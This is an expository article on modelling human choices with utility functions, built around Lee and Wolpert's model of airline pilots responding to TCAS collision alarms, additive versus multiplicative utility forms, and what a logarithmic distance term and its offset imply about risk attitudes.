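# Utility functions for modelling human decision-makers: logarithmic distance terms and weights drawn from interviews

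## Modelling a person with a utility function: the example of pilots avoiding a collision

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice. Economists, psychologists and engineers use these functions to predict what people will do, assuming that people tend to pick the option with the highest number. A modeller can ask people what matters to them and write their answers as a formula, or can observe their choices and find a formula that fits.

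Most of these formulas consist of attributes and weights. An attribute is one measurable aspect of an outcome that the person cares about, and a weight is the constant that multiplies that attribute's term. Suppose a modeller gives each minute of a commuter's travel a utility of −1 and each euro of fare a utility of −3. A 40-minute bus ride for €2 then scores −46 and a 30-minute train ride for €5 scores −45, so the modeller predicts that the commuter will take the train.

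People often have to choose before they know how things will turn out. The standard way to model these choices is to use expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If the train runs 20 minutes late one day in ten, its expected utility is 0.9 × (−45) + 0.1 × (−65) = −47, and the predicted choice changes from the train to the bus.

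Utilities yield no prediction until the modeller adds a choice rule, an assumption that turns them into choices. The simplest rule has the person always take the option with the highest expected utility. Under it the commuter rides the bus every single day, however thin the margin, and real people are not that regular. The logit rule makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

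Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is its expected utility, the sum runs over all the available options b, and λ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the person responds to differences in utility. With λ = 1, the commuter, who prefers the bus by one point, takes it 73% of the time. With λ = 5 they take it more than 99% of the time, and as λ approaches zero the probability approaches 50%. Unlike the best-option rule, which uses only the ranking of the options, the logit rule also uses the size of the gaps between their utilities.

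The same mathematics has other uses, which are judged by different standards. A decision analyst advising a client wants a function that expresses the client's considered aims, and may well recommend something the client would never have done unprompted. Theorists of rationality ask which patterns of preference are consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. A predictive function only has to match what the person does. It may include laziness, habit or undue deference if those affect the choice, and the modeller need not suppose that the person does any arithmetic.

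### TCAS and the resolution advisory

Airline pilots responding to a collision alarm are a convenient case for this kind of modelling because they face one quick decision with a few measurable consequences. The alarm comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time left until the closest approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) describes two stages of alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew of another aircraft 20 to 48 seconds before the projected closest approach, depending on altitude. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory (RA) follows at 15 to 35 seconds, instructing the crew to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. RAs never involve turns. When both aircraft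 carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) requires TCAS version 7.1 or its successor, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. On 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing 787 were flying towards each other at about 36,000 feet near the Canary Islands when the TCAS alarm sounded in both cockpits. The Airbus descended 500 feet and the Boeing climbed 400, according to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026), a report by the German aviation site aero.de, and both flights continued safely.

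The system works as designed only if the crew starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The FAA advises pilots to comply at once unless the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or the crew has definitely seen the aircraft that set off the alarm and can keep clear of it. Pilots therefore have some room for judgement, and they might use more of it than the guidance allows.

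### Three priorities and a formula

Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, set out to model that judgement. TCAS's designers had assumed a pilot who waits five seconds and then flies the RA exactly, though radar data from the Boston area had already shown many real pilots doing something else. Lee and Wolpert, who both worked at NASA's Ames site in California, built their alternative on interviews with pilots. They do not say how many pilots they spoke to or what they asked, but they report that three priorities dominated:

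- **Avoid collision.** Pilots will do whatever is necessary to avoid hitting the other aircraft, and their fear grows as it gets closer.
- **Stay on course.** A deviation costs time, fuel and effort, so a pilot who thinks the alarm is false would rather carry on.
- **Obey TCAS.** Pilots who feel uncertain incline towards following the RA.

Lee and Wolpert suggest that training, a readiness to follow orders or even blind trust in the system may explain the last of these. An adviser would hesitate to build blind trust into a recommendation, but it belongs in a forecast if pilots act on it. The three priorities become three terms:

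u = α1 log(δ + d_min) − α2 |ż − a| − α3 |T − a|

The symbols have the following meanings:

- u is the pilot's utility for an outcome.
- a is the vertical speed the pilot chooses, anywhere from a descent of 50 feet per second to a climb of 50.
- d_min is the minimum separation, the smallest distance between the two aircraft over the whole encounter.
- δ is the offset, a small positive constant that keeps the logarithm finite if the distance is zero.
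- ż is the aircraft's vertical speed at the moment of decision, so |ż − a| is the size of the change of course.
- T is the vertical speed that the RA calls for, which in the model is a climb or descent at 25 or 42 feet per second, or level flight. |T − a| is then the size of the departure from the RA.
- α1, α2 and α3 are positive weights.

Because of the logarithm, a given change in separation affects utility more when the aircraft are close together than when they are far apart. Lee and Wolpert report only the order of the weights, α1 > α2 > α3.

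Because α2 is larger than α3, the wish to obey an RA can never by itself move a pilot in level flight off course. Suppose the RA is to climb at 25 feet per second. Each foot per second of climb, up to 25, lowers the pilot's utility by α2 for leaving the present course and raises it by α3 for moving towards the RA, which is a net loss. The wish to obey only makes this loss smaller, and the pilot climbs if the extra separation seems worth the loss that remains. Beyond 25 feet per second, and for any descent, each further foot per second lowers utility by α2 + α3.

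Some invented numbers show how this leads a pilot to ignore an alarm. Let α1 = 30, α2 = 1, α3 = 0.5 and δ = 1 foot, and use natural logarithms. If the alarm is real, staying level brings the aircraft within 100 feet of each other, while climbing as instructed keeps them 500 feet apart. If it is false, they pass at 2,000 feet whatever the pilot does. The utilities are then:

| | Stay level | Climb at 25 ft/s |
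|---|---|---|
| Alarm is real | 126.0 | 161.5 |
| Alarm is false | 215.5 | 203.0 |

Climbing gains 35.5 points if the alarm is real and loses 12.5 if it is false, so a pilot who maximises expected utility will climb only if they think the chance of a real threat is above about 26%. Halving α1 doubles this threshold to 52%.

This mechanism underlies a point Lee and Wolpert make to alarm designers. They argue that a high rate of false alarms is a problem when pilots have a utility function like this one, because the pilots then have good reason to disregard the system, but that it is not bad in itself. The size of the problem depends on the weights, for which Lee and Wolpert give no values. They write that the function should be learned from data, which they were working on in a separate project, and that for the time being they had based it on intuition gained from the interviews.

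A related NASA model does assign numbers to its weights. In *Using Game Theoretic Models to Predict Pilot Behavior*, Yildiz, Lee and Brat imagine two pilots approaching the same airport at about the same time, each hoping to land first. Their utility function has five terms, weighted 0.5 for separation from the other aircraft, 0.4 for not being sent off the approach by the controller, 0.3 for keeping close to the required speed, 0.2 for early arrival and 0.1 for saving effort. They divide each term by its largest possible value so that the terms are of comparable size before weighting. The weights are still assumptions, and Yildiz and colleagues, too, point out that machine learning could estimate them from real data.

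### How the model pilot chooses

Minimum separation depends on what both aircraft do, so each pilot has to guess the other's move, knowing that the other is guessing too. Lee and Wolpert limit this regress with level-K thinking, an idea from experimental game theory in which each player assumes that the others reason one level less deeply. A level-0 pilot does not reason about anyone and picks a vertical speed at random from a bell curve centred on the RA, with a standard deviation of 20 feet per second. A level-1 pilot responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 pilot to a level-1 opponent. Every pilot in the simulations is at level 2, in line with experiments in which most people reasoned somewhere between levels 1 and 2.

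The decision itself goes as follows:

1. The pilot receives the RA and a blurred view of the situation. The simulation takes the true state of both aircraft and adds random errors, with a standard deviation of 100 feet for each horizontal coordinate and 20 feet for altitude.
2. The pilot thinks of five candidate vertical speeds, drawn at random from the whole range of −50 to 50 feet per second.
3. The pilot imagines ten versions of the situation that fit the RA and the blurred view, each with a move by a level-1 opponent, and works out how each candidate would fare in them.
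4. The pilot averages the utilities for each candidate, giving more weight to the versions that fit the evidence better, and takes the candidate with the highest average.

The aircraft responds five seconds later, and the pilot holds the chosen speed for the rest of the encounter. The numbers five and ten are hand-picked, as is level 2. Both numbers match those in an earlier workshop paper, Lee and Wolpert (2010), in *Game Theoretic Modeling of Human Behavior in Mid-Air Encounters*.

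The model uses the RA in two ways. It appears in the utility function as an order, with the weight α3, and it also serves as evidence. When the pilot imagines where the other aircraft might be, the simulation discards any scenario in which TCAS would not have issued that RA. A pilot with no inclination to obey could therefore still climb on a climb RA, because the RA gives information about the threat.

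A pilot with a single candidate would choose at random, and one with unlimited candidates and unlimited imagined situations would be a perfect maximiser. With five candidates, the choice still depends a good deal on luck. Unless the best vertical speed lies near the end of the range, the chance that none of the five falls within 10 feet per second of it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about a third. Two pilots with identical utilities and information can therefore behave quite differently, and the model produces this variation without the logit rule. *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Wolpert and colleagues, 2012) lists several rules that could replace this procedure, including quantal response equilibrium, which in its usual form has every player choose by the logit rule while correctly anticipating how often the others will err.

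Lee and Wolpert justify the small samples with satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. They cite an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, who offered people a list of sums and paid them the answer to whichever sum they picked. Most people stopped calculating once they had found a high enough answer. The model pilot differs slightly, since it has no standard of "good enough" and always compares all its candidates before choosing. Lee and Wolpert defend level-K thinking as a good way to predict the aggregate outcomes of interactions, and don't claim that people really reason in levels.

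### What happens when the weights change

Lee and Wolpert varied the model's parameters to see which assumptions matter. Each simulated encounter begins with two aircraft 40 to 60 seconds from collision, and each data point averages 1,800 encounters. The model uses the pilot's utility function to predict behaviour, but they score the results with a separate function, social welfare, which represents what the designer or regulator wants from the system as a whole. In these runs, social welfare is the minimum separation between the aircraft, or zero if they come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

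Average separation increased with a higher α1 (a stronger desire to avoid collision) and with a lower α2 (less attachment to the present course). Lee and Wolpert suggest that such results could help to put a value on training, rules or incentives that change what pilots care about. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, because α1 rewards separation and separation is also the outcome being measured. A model that gave the opposite result would probably contain a mistake. The size of the effect would be more informative, but it depends on the starting weights, which are a matter of judgement.

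In other runs, separation fell faster when Lee and Wolpert blurred the pilot's view than when they added the same proportion of noise to the TCAS sensors. They take this to suggest that the model pilots learn more from their general view of the situation than from the RA, and mention that a funder might consider this when choosing between better cockpit displays and better sensors. But they acknowledge that their model of what pilots see is very crude. It ignores blind spots and lapses of attention, and makes an aircraft directly behind as visible as one straight ahead. Larger safety buffers in the TCAS logic increased separation, but the score does not penalise the extra alarms they cause. Pilots who considered more candidates and imagined more situations also kept further apart.

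The simulation leaves out some of the hardest moments in a real encounter. TCAS can strengthen or reverse its first instruction if the geometry changes, so a pilot who has just started to climb may then be told to descend. Lee and Wolpert discarded every encounter of this kind because they thought a contradictory second instruction might confuse pilots in ways that would need a separate model. They also gave all pilots the same utility function. They caution that the study uses simplified models and uncalibrated parameters, say its main purpose is to demonstrate the technique, and recommend refining the model with experimental data in a further study.

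## Adding objectives together, and what a weight means

Lee and Wolpert's formula is a sum of three terms, so it models a pilot for whom a gain on one attribute can offset a loss on another, at a rate that doesn't depend on the third. Economists and decision analysts have worked out exactly which preferences fit this form, and the conditions are stricter for gambles than for sure outcomes.

### Sums for sure outcomes

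Imagine the commuter choosing between a bus and a train that are equally crowded. If the choice never depends on how crowded they both are, whatever the times and fares, then time and fare together are preferentially independent of crowding. In general, let y stand for the levels of some of the attributes, z for the levels of all the others, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". The attributes in y are preferentially independent of those in z if, for all levels,

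(y, z) ≽ (y′, z) implies (y, z′) ≽ (y′, z′)

The attributes are mutually preferentially independent if this holds for every way of splitting them into two groups. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that a person who meets this condition ranks outcomes as if by a sum,

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

with a separate function for each attribute. The converse is easy to see. When two outcomes share the same z, the terms for z cancel and cannot affect the comparison.

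The theorem, as restated in *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022), also requires that small changes in an outcome never cause a jump in the ranking, and that at least three of the attributes matter to the person. With only two attributes, the condition requires little more than that a cheaper journey is better at any duration and a shorter one is better at any fare, and some preferences that meet it can't be represented by a sum. Two attributes therefore need an extra condition, which comes from a geometrical result by G. Thomsen that Debreu used. It requires that if (x₁, y₂) ~ (x₂, y₁) and (x₂, y₃) ~ (x₃, y₂), then (x₁, y₃) ~ (x₃, y₁), where ~ means that the person is indifferent between the two outcomes.

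*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) gives an example of preferences that are not additive: the value of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich depends partly on the ratio of the two fillings. Suppose the ideal sandwich has 4 mm of each. With 4 mm of jelly, Abbas's formula gives a value of 100% for 4 mm of peanut butter and 56% for 2 mm. With 2 mm of jelly the order reverses, because the value is still 56% for 2 mm of peanut butter but zero for 4 mm. A sum of a peanut butter term and a jelly term cannot produce that reversal.

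Reversals like this are fairly easy to spot, but shifts in trade-offs are harder. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) describes independence as a natural assumption in many domains for a single attribute, but a more stringent one for a group, because the trade-offs inside the group must not change with anything outside it. When money is one of the attributes, a buyer who would pay €50 extra for a larger screen on one laptop would have to be willing to pay the same on every laptop, however heavy or slow.

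Abbas also objects to the weighted sum wₓx + w_y·y because the wealth a person would want in return for some of their air depends on how much air they have left. This is a good objection to straight-line terms, but a sum avoids the problem if its air term is curved and rises steeply when air is scarce. The pilot formula has a curved term for separation and straight-line terms for the other two attributes.

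For that formula, the hard part of the condition is that the pilot must trade course changes against disobedience at the same rate whether the aircraft pass at 200 feet or 2,000. A pilot's rate might easily vary. After a near miss, they may dread having to explain why they disregarded the RA and not care about the fuel, while after a harmless pass they may care only about the fuel.

Analysts can check the condition by asking people about pairs of attributes. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes doing so with Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an American group of engineering consultancies that wanted to quantify its objectives. Most pairs seemed to pass. The planning committee dropped one attribute that caused trouble, the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, after deciding that retained earnings and staff pay already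 covered it. A failed check can therefore mean that the modeller has chosen the wrong attributes, and it may be better to change those before giving up on adding objectives together.

### Sums for gambles

A pilot who hears an alarm doesn't know what will follow from each move, so the model has to rank gambles. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, warn that a sum which ranks sure outcomes correctly may still rank gambles incorrectly. For example, the product xy and the sum log x + log y rank all sure outcomes identically when x and y are positive, because the sum is the logarithm of the product. If the choice is between (4, 4) for certain and an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9), the product is 16 for the certain option and averages 41 for the gamble, so the gamble ranks higher. With natural logarithms, the sum is 2.77 for the certain option and averages 2.20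 for the gamble, so the certain option ranks higher.

The condition that justifies a sum for gambles is additive independence. It requires that the person care only about the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately, and not about which levels of different attributes occur together. For two attributes this means that, for all levels,

½(x, y) + ½(x′, y′) ~ ½(x, y′) + ½(x′, y)

where each side is an even-chance gamble between two outcomes. Peter Fishburn defined independence through special pairs of gambles in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, published in 1965, and proved that the utility function is then a sum of one function per attribute. His proof does not assume continuity and puts no restriction on what the attributes are. The two-attribute case takes one line. Give some reference outcome (x₀, y₀) a utility of zero, and the indifference above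 yields u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y), which is a function of x plus a function of y.

*Min-Additive Utility Functions* (Lamar, 2009) describes a standard case that violates the condition. A project manager cares about cost and schedule. Gamble A offers an even chance of finishing on budget but unacceptably late, or on time but unacceptably over budget. Gamble B offers an even chance of succeeding on both or failing on both. If each attribute scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the weights add up to 1, both gambles have an expected utility of one half. But only B gives the project any chance of success, so most managers would presumably prefer it. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) makes the same point with health and wealth.

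A similar test applies to pilots. Suppose the two aircraft are equally likely to pass at 100 feet or at 2,000 feet, and the pilot must change vertical speed by 25 feet per second in one of these cases. The departure from the RA is the same in both. The pilot formula implies that the pilot is indifferent to which case requires the change. A real pilot might well prefer to make it when the aircraft pass at 100 feet, because the danger would justify the fuel.

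This would affect the model's predictions. In the earlier example with invented weights, the pilot climbed only if they thought the chance of a real threat was above about 26%. If changing course loses the pilot no points when the threat is real, the gain from climbing in that case rises from 35.5 points to 60.5, and the threshold falls to 17%. The additive formula would then overstate how often pilots ignore alarms, even if its weights were right for false alarms.

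### Multiplying when adding fails

The usual next step is to replace additive independence with a weaker condition, utility independence, which Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the person's preferences among gambles on it stay the same whatever fixed levels the others take. In symbols, x is utility independent of y if

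u(x, y) = g(y) + h(y) · u(x, y₀), with h(y) > 0

If x is utility independent of y, the level of y may raise or lower the stakes on x, but it can't change which gamble on x the person prefers. Utility independence need not be mutual, so y may still not be utility independent of x.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* contains the main result, which Abbas sets out. If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum or takes the multiplicative form

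1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Here each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute i to 1 at the best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome that has attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. K is not a free choice, because an outcome that is best in every respect must have a utility of 1, so 1 + K has to equal the product of all the (1 + Kkᵢ). With two attributes, the formula multiplies out to

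u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

If k₁ and k₂ add to 1, the last term vanishes and the function is a plain sum. If the project manager gives a utility of 0.3 to a project that succeeds on one attribute and fails on the other, gamble A is worth 0.3 and gamble B is worth 0.5, so the manager takes B. If one success is nearly as good as two, and k₁ and k₂ are both 0.7, A is worth 0.7 and B is still worth 0.5, so the manager takes A.

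Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) shows that the multiplicative form requires only n assumptions about a person's preferences over n attributes, so there is no need to check every group of attributes. Each assumption is about trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on a single one. Thurston and Tian (2013), in *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System for Design Evaluation under Uncertainty*, put the multiplicative form into a program that helps engineers choose materials for car bumpers. The program works out each user's function from their answers to questions about lotteries. For a typical, cautious truck designer it chose a plain steel bumper, and for one less averse to risk it added a plastic cover and a foam energy absorber.

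If single attributes are utility independent but groups are not, the modeller needs the multilinear form, which has a constant for every combination of attributes, so three attributes need 7 constants and ten need 1,023. Lamar objects that there are too many constants and that many of them mean nothing to the person who has to supply them. His alternative combines the sum with the lowest single-attribute utility, which counts for more as it approaches zero. It needs no constants beyond the weights of the sum, and it gives the project manager's gambles utilities of 0 and 0.5.

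If one factor in the multiplicative form becomes negative, the person's preferences on all the other attributes reverse. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) shows that, under its independence assumptions, a utility function with no upper or lower bound must either be a sum or involve reversals of this kind. A modeller multiplying the pilot's terms together would have to check for these reversals, because the logarithm of a distance is unbounded unless something like the offset δ and a maximum range limits it.

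Many analysts add the terms up anyway. Winterfeldt and Fischer report that sums approximate other models rather well, provided that each attribute's utility only rises or only falls as its level increases. They also point out that a rigorous test is impossible in complex real decisions, because people would have to rank complicated options consistently, and they want an analyst's help because they can't. This is a reasonable defence when an analyst wants a rough ranking of options, but a weaker one when the model has to predict the point at which a pilot will start to obey an alarm, since a modest departure from additivity in the example above moved that point from 26% to 17%.

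### Weights are exchange rates

If a sum is acceptable, the weights determine how much of one attribute the person would give up for another. The commuter's weights of −1 per minute and −3 per euro mean that they would pay a euro to save three minutes. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes neither these rates nor which option is best. Under the logit rule, it has the same effect as multiplying λ by that number.

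The size of a weight depends on the units, so it does not by itself measure importance. If the modeller states fares in cents, the commuter's weight on the fare shrinks from −3 to −0.03. Time then has a much larger weight than the fare, but the commuter still takes the same bus.

The same thing happens in the pilot formula. If α2 is 1 when the modeller measures vertical speed in feet per second, a change of 25 feet per second lowers the pilot's utility by 25 points. In feet per minute that change is 1,500, so α2 must be 1/60 to have the same effect. Dividing α2 by 60 does not change the pilot's behaviour. α1 stays the same because it multiplies the logarithm of a distance. It would stay the same even if the modeller measured that distance in metres instead of feet, since the switch only adds a constant to the logarithm (as long as δ is converted too).

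Lee and Wolpert make α1 the largest weight because avoiding a collision is the pilot's highest priority. That ranking has no meaning unless the units are given. If vertical speed is measured in feet per second, a pilot with α1 = 15 and α2 = 1 fits the ranking. In thousands of feet per minute, a common scale on cockpit instruments, the same pilot has α1 = 15 and α2 = 16.7, which reverses the order. A trade-off rate would be more meaningful, such as how large a change of vertical speed the pilot would accept to increase the separation from 500 feet to 1,000. With α1 = 30, α2 = 1 in feet per second and an offset of 1 foot, and leaving the RA aside, the answer is about 21 feet per second, and changing the units doesn't alter it. A modeller could ask pilots that question, but the choice of method for asking it raises further problems.

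Some modellers remove the units by dividing each attribute by its range, as Yildiz and colleagues did for their approaching pilots. A weight then expresses the value of going from one end of the range to the other, so it depends on where the modeller has put the ends. One fault Keeney finds in the 1972 scheme of Woodward-Clyde's first planning committee is that it weighted the objectives without explicitly considering the ranges of their attributes. The committee measured two of the attributes as a percentage of the firm's fees. Retained earnings had a weight of 0.12 and a range of 0 to 8%, while professional development had a weight of 0.05 and a range of 0 to 2%. Dividing each weight by its range gives an average value per percentage point of 0.015 for retained earnings and 0.025 for professional development. The scheme therefore values a percentage point of fees more as professional development,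 even though retained earnings have more than twice the weight. Nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the committee believed this.

### The wish to obey and the wish to stay on course

The order of α2 and α3 is meaningful because both weights multiply a vertical speed. Any change of units multiplies both weights by the same number, so if α2 is larger than α3 in one unit, it is larger in all of them. Lee and Wolpert make α2 larger, which is why the wish to obey could not by itself move a pilot in level flight off course. A short derivation, not theirs, extends this result to any current vertical speed and any RA.

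Suppose the pilot cannot tell which move would give more separation, so that the expected value of the logarithmic term is the same for all of them. The best move is then whichever has the lowest cost

C(a) = α2|ż − a| + α3|T − a|

The distance from ż to T is never more than the distance from ż to a plus the distance from a to T, so |T − a| is at least |T − ż| − |ż − a|. Substituting this into the cost gives

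C(a) ≥ α3|T − ż| + (α2 − α3)|ż − a|

The first term on the right is the penalty for keeping the current vertical speed. The second is positive for every other speed whenever α2 is larger than α3. Keeping the current speed is therefore the best choice whatever the RA is, even if α2 is only slightly larger than α3.

For example, suppose the aircraft is in level flight (ż = 0) with an RA to climb at 25 feet per second (T = 25), and α2 = 2 and α3 = 1. Holding course loses 25 points and obeying loses 50. Swapping the two weights would reverse these penalties, and the pilot would follow the RA exactly.

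So a pilot with this utility function ignores the RA when they have no idea which way to go. The interviewed pilots said they were inclined to follow TCAS when they felt uncertain. Lee and Wolpert restate this as a tendency to follow RAs when all else is equal, a weaker claim that the formula does satisfy. Given a choice between climbing and descending at 25 feet per second, which change course equally, the pilot in the example would choose the climb that TCAS advises. But in level flight, all else is not equal between obeying and carrying on, because only obeying requires a manoeuvre.

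The simulated pilot behaves a little differently, since it chooses from only five random vertical speeds and its current speed will almost never be among them. With the weights above and no information about separation, it climbs about 72% of the time, because a small climb has higher utility than an equally small descent. The objective of obeying TCAS therefore affects the direction of the manoeuvre but does very little to produce compliance. The chance that the pilot picks a speed within 5 feet per second of the one in the TCAS advisory is only about 10%, the same as for a single speed drawn at random.

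A defender of the formula can reply that a pilot who has just received an RA is no longer so ignorant. In the simulation, TCAS chooses the direction that offers the most vertical separation, after ruling out any direction that the other aircraft has already announced. It then picks the gentlest RA that achieves the minimum safe distance. As evidence, the RA then favours obeying through the separation term, and obeying beats holding course if

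α1 × (gain in the expected value of log(δ + d_min)) > (α2 − α3)|T − ż|

With α1 = 30 and the other numbers as before, the gain has to exceed 25/30, or about 0.83. Ignoring the offset, the pilot must expect obeying to multiply the separation by about 2.3. If the pilot had no wish to obey (α3 = 0), the separation would have to grow more than fivefold, so α3 still makes a difference once the pilot has some other reason to move.

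I think this reply answers the objection that, under the formula, uncertain pilots must ignore the RA, but it changes what the interviews are evidence for.

The pilots' remark would then describe their trust in the information from TCAS. That trust belongs in the model's account of beliefs, so the modeller would learn little about α3 from the remark. The simulations only partly support the reply. Separation fell quickly when Lee and Wolpert blurred the pilots' view, so the RA did not make up for what the pilots could no longer see.

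Another possibility is that the pilots meant what they said, and that their willingness to defer grows as their own picture of the situation gets worse. A constant α3 can't represent this, so the modeller would need a weight that rises with the pilot's uncertainty and exceeds α2 when that uncertainty is high enough. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could put pilots in a simulator, leave them unsure where the other aircraft is, and tell them that the RA is unreliable. Pilots who follow TCAS for its information should then stop complying, while those who simply defer to it should keep complying.

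## What a logarithm of distance says about a person

The pilot formula has one curved term, α1 log(δ + d_min), for the separation between the aircraft. A modeller who uses a logarithm for separation makes specific claims about the pilot, including which risks they will take and how steeply they will climb. These claims follow from the general term α log(δ + d), where d is a distance, δ is the offset and α is a positive weight. All logarithms here are natural.

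### Near and far, loss and gain

The marginal utility of distance is the utility that one more foot adds. For this term it is the derivative with respect to d:

α / (δ + d)

With α = 1 and δ = 1 foot, an extra foot adds about 0.01 at a separation of 100 feet and 0.001 at 1,000 feet. Doubling the distance adds

α log(δ + 2d) − α log(δ + d) = α log((δ + 2d) / (δ + d))

When d is much larger than δ, the fraction is close to 2, and the gain is close to α log 2, or 0.69α, whatever the starting distance. Going from 100 feet to 200 is therefore worth about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The same holds for tripling or any other ratio, and among continuous functions only the logarithm has this property exactly. In effect, the modeller is claiming that pilots judge separations by their ratios.

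The same increase in distance adds more utility when the aircraft are close. With α = 1 and δ = 1 foot, going from 100 feet to 200 adds 0.69, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 adds 0.10. Losses also outweigh equal gains from the same starting point. From 500 feet, losing 400 subtracts 1.60 and gaining 400 adds 0.59.

A modeller would have to test these two asymmetries differently. To compare near with far, they could ask how large a change of course a pilot would accept for each certain improvement. To compare losses with gains, they would need to offer gambles. A pilot who has this term in their utility function and expects to pass at 500 feet would refuse an even chance of losing or gaining 400 feet, and would want a possible gain of about 1,980 feet before risking a loss of 400. Somebody could value certain distances by their ratios and still be bolder or more cautious about gambles than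 this, but the pilot formula can't represent such a person because it uses one curve for both.

A logarithm of distance gives a loss more effect than an equal gain, but because the curve is smooth, the difference fades as the changes get smaller. From 500 feet, the drop in utility from losing 4 feet is only 0.8% larger than the rise from gaining 4 feet. This differs from loss aversion, in which a loss matters more than an equal gain even when both are tiny. A modeller who wants loss aversion has to put a kink in the curve at the pilot's starting point.

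The logit rule turns this term into a power, because exp(λα log(δ + d)) equals (δ + d) raised to the power λα. If two moves differ only in that one gives twice the separation, a pilot will pick that move about twice as often as the other when λα = 1, and about eight times as often when λα = 3.

### How bad is zero?

At zero distance the term equals α log δ. Without the offset δ, it would be minus infinity, and so would the expected utility of any move with some chance of zero separation. The pilot would then have no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a collision to an even chance. Lee and Wolpert describe δ only as "a small positive constant", but different small values can imply pilots with very different preferences.

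Take an even chance of passing at 0 or 1,000 feet. The certain distance c that is equally good satisfies

log(δ + c) = ½ log δ + ½ log(δ + 1000)

Taking exponentials of both sides gives

c = √(δ(δ + 1000)) − δ

The distance c is about 3 feet for δ = 0.01, 31 feet for δ = 1 and 232 feet for δ = 100. With δ = 0.01, the pilot would rather pass at 4 feet for certain, a distance at which two airliners would collide, than take an even chance of passing at 1,000 feet. As δ grows further, c approaches 500 feet, the average of the two outcomes, and the pilot becomes indifferent to risk.

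The earlier example with invented weights shows how much this matters for predictions. In that example, the pilot climbed if they put the chance of a real threat above 26%. The table gives that threshold for three offsets, along with a variant in which staying level when the threat is real leaves no separation instead of 100 feet.

| Offset | Staying level leaves 100 feet | Staying level leaves 0 feet |
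|---|---|---|
| 0.01 feet | 26% | 4% |
| 1 foot | 26% | 7% |
| 100 feet | 38% | 23% |

Economists face the same problem when they take the logarithm of a variable such as earnings and some people earn nothing. They often add a constant first. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) re-estimated ten published treatment effects after multiplying the outcome by 100, as if switching from dollars to cents, and some of the estimates changed by more than 100%. The paper approximates the size of the change as log 100, or 4.6, times the treatment's effect on the share of people with outcomes above zero. The estimates depend on the units whichever fixed constant c is used in log(c + Y), where Y is the outcome.

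Dividing δ by 100 lowers the utility of zero separation by 4.6α1 and hardly changes the utility of large separations, so the probability of zero separation has more influence on the pilot's choice. According to *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022), very small constants shift the emphasis in a regression to whether the outcome is positive. A pilot with a very small δ would likewise come close to minimising the probability of zero separation, and would consider the actual distance only when that probability was the same for two moves.

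A small offset matters little for a pilot who averages over a great many possible situations, because simulated separations vary continuously and almost never equal zero. If every separation from 0 to 1,000 feet is equally likely, the guaranteed distance that is equally good is 368 feet with an offset of 0.01 feet, 370 feet with 1 foot and 414 feet with 100 feet. But the model pilot imagines only ten situations, so a single near-zero separation among them can still decide the choice.

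The size of the aircraft also causes a problem, because the simulation represents each one as a point. Two airliners whose centres pass 20 feet apart will almost certainly collide. With δ = 1 foot, increasing the distance from 1 foot to 20 adds 2.35α to the utility, while increasing it from 20 feet to 200 adds only 2.26α. The function therefore gives more weight to the difference between two collisions than to the difference between a collision and a miss. With δ = 100 feet, the two gains are a much more sensible 0.17α and 0.92α. Alternatively, the modeller could keep a small δ and measure the distance between the nearest parts of the two aircraft.

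### The link with time to contact

Let r be the current distance between two objects and ṙ its rate of change, which is negative while they approach. The rate of change of log distance is then

d(log r)/dt = ṙ / r

The rate of change of log distance is ṙ/r, which is the closing speed divided by the distance, with a minus sign. If the closing speed stays constant, the time to contact is τ = −r/ṙ, so log distance falls at a rate of 1/τ. Two aircraft 30,000 feet apart and closing at 1,500 feet per second are 20 seconds from contact, and their log distance is falling at 0.05 per second. At 15,000 feet, they are 10 seconds from contact and it is falling at 0.10 per second.

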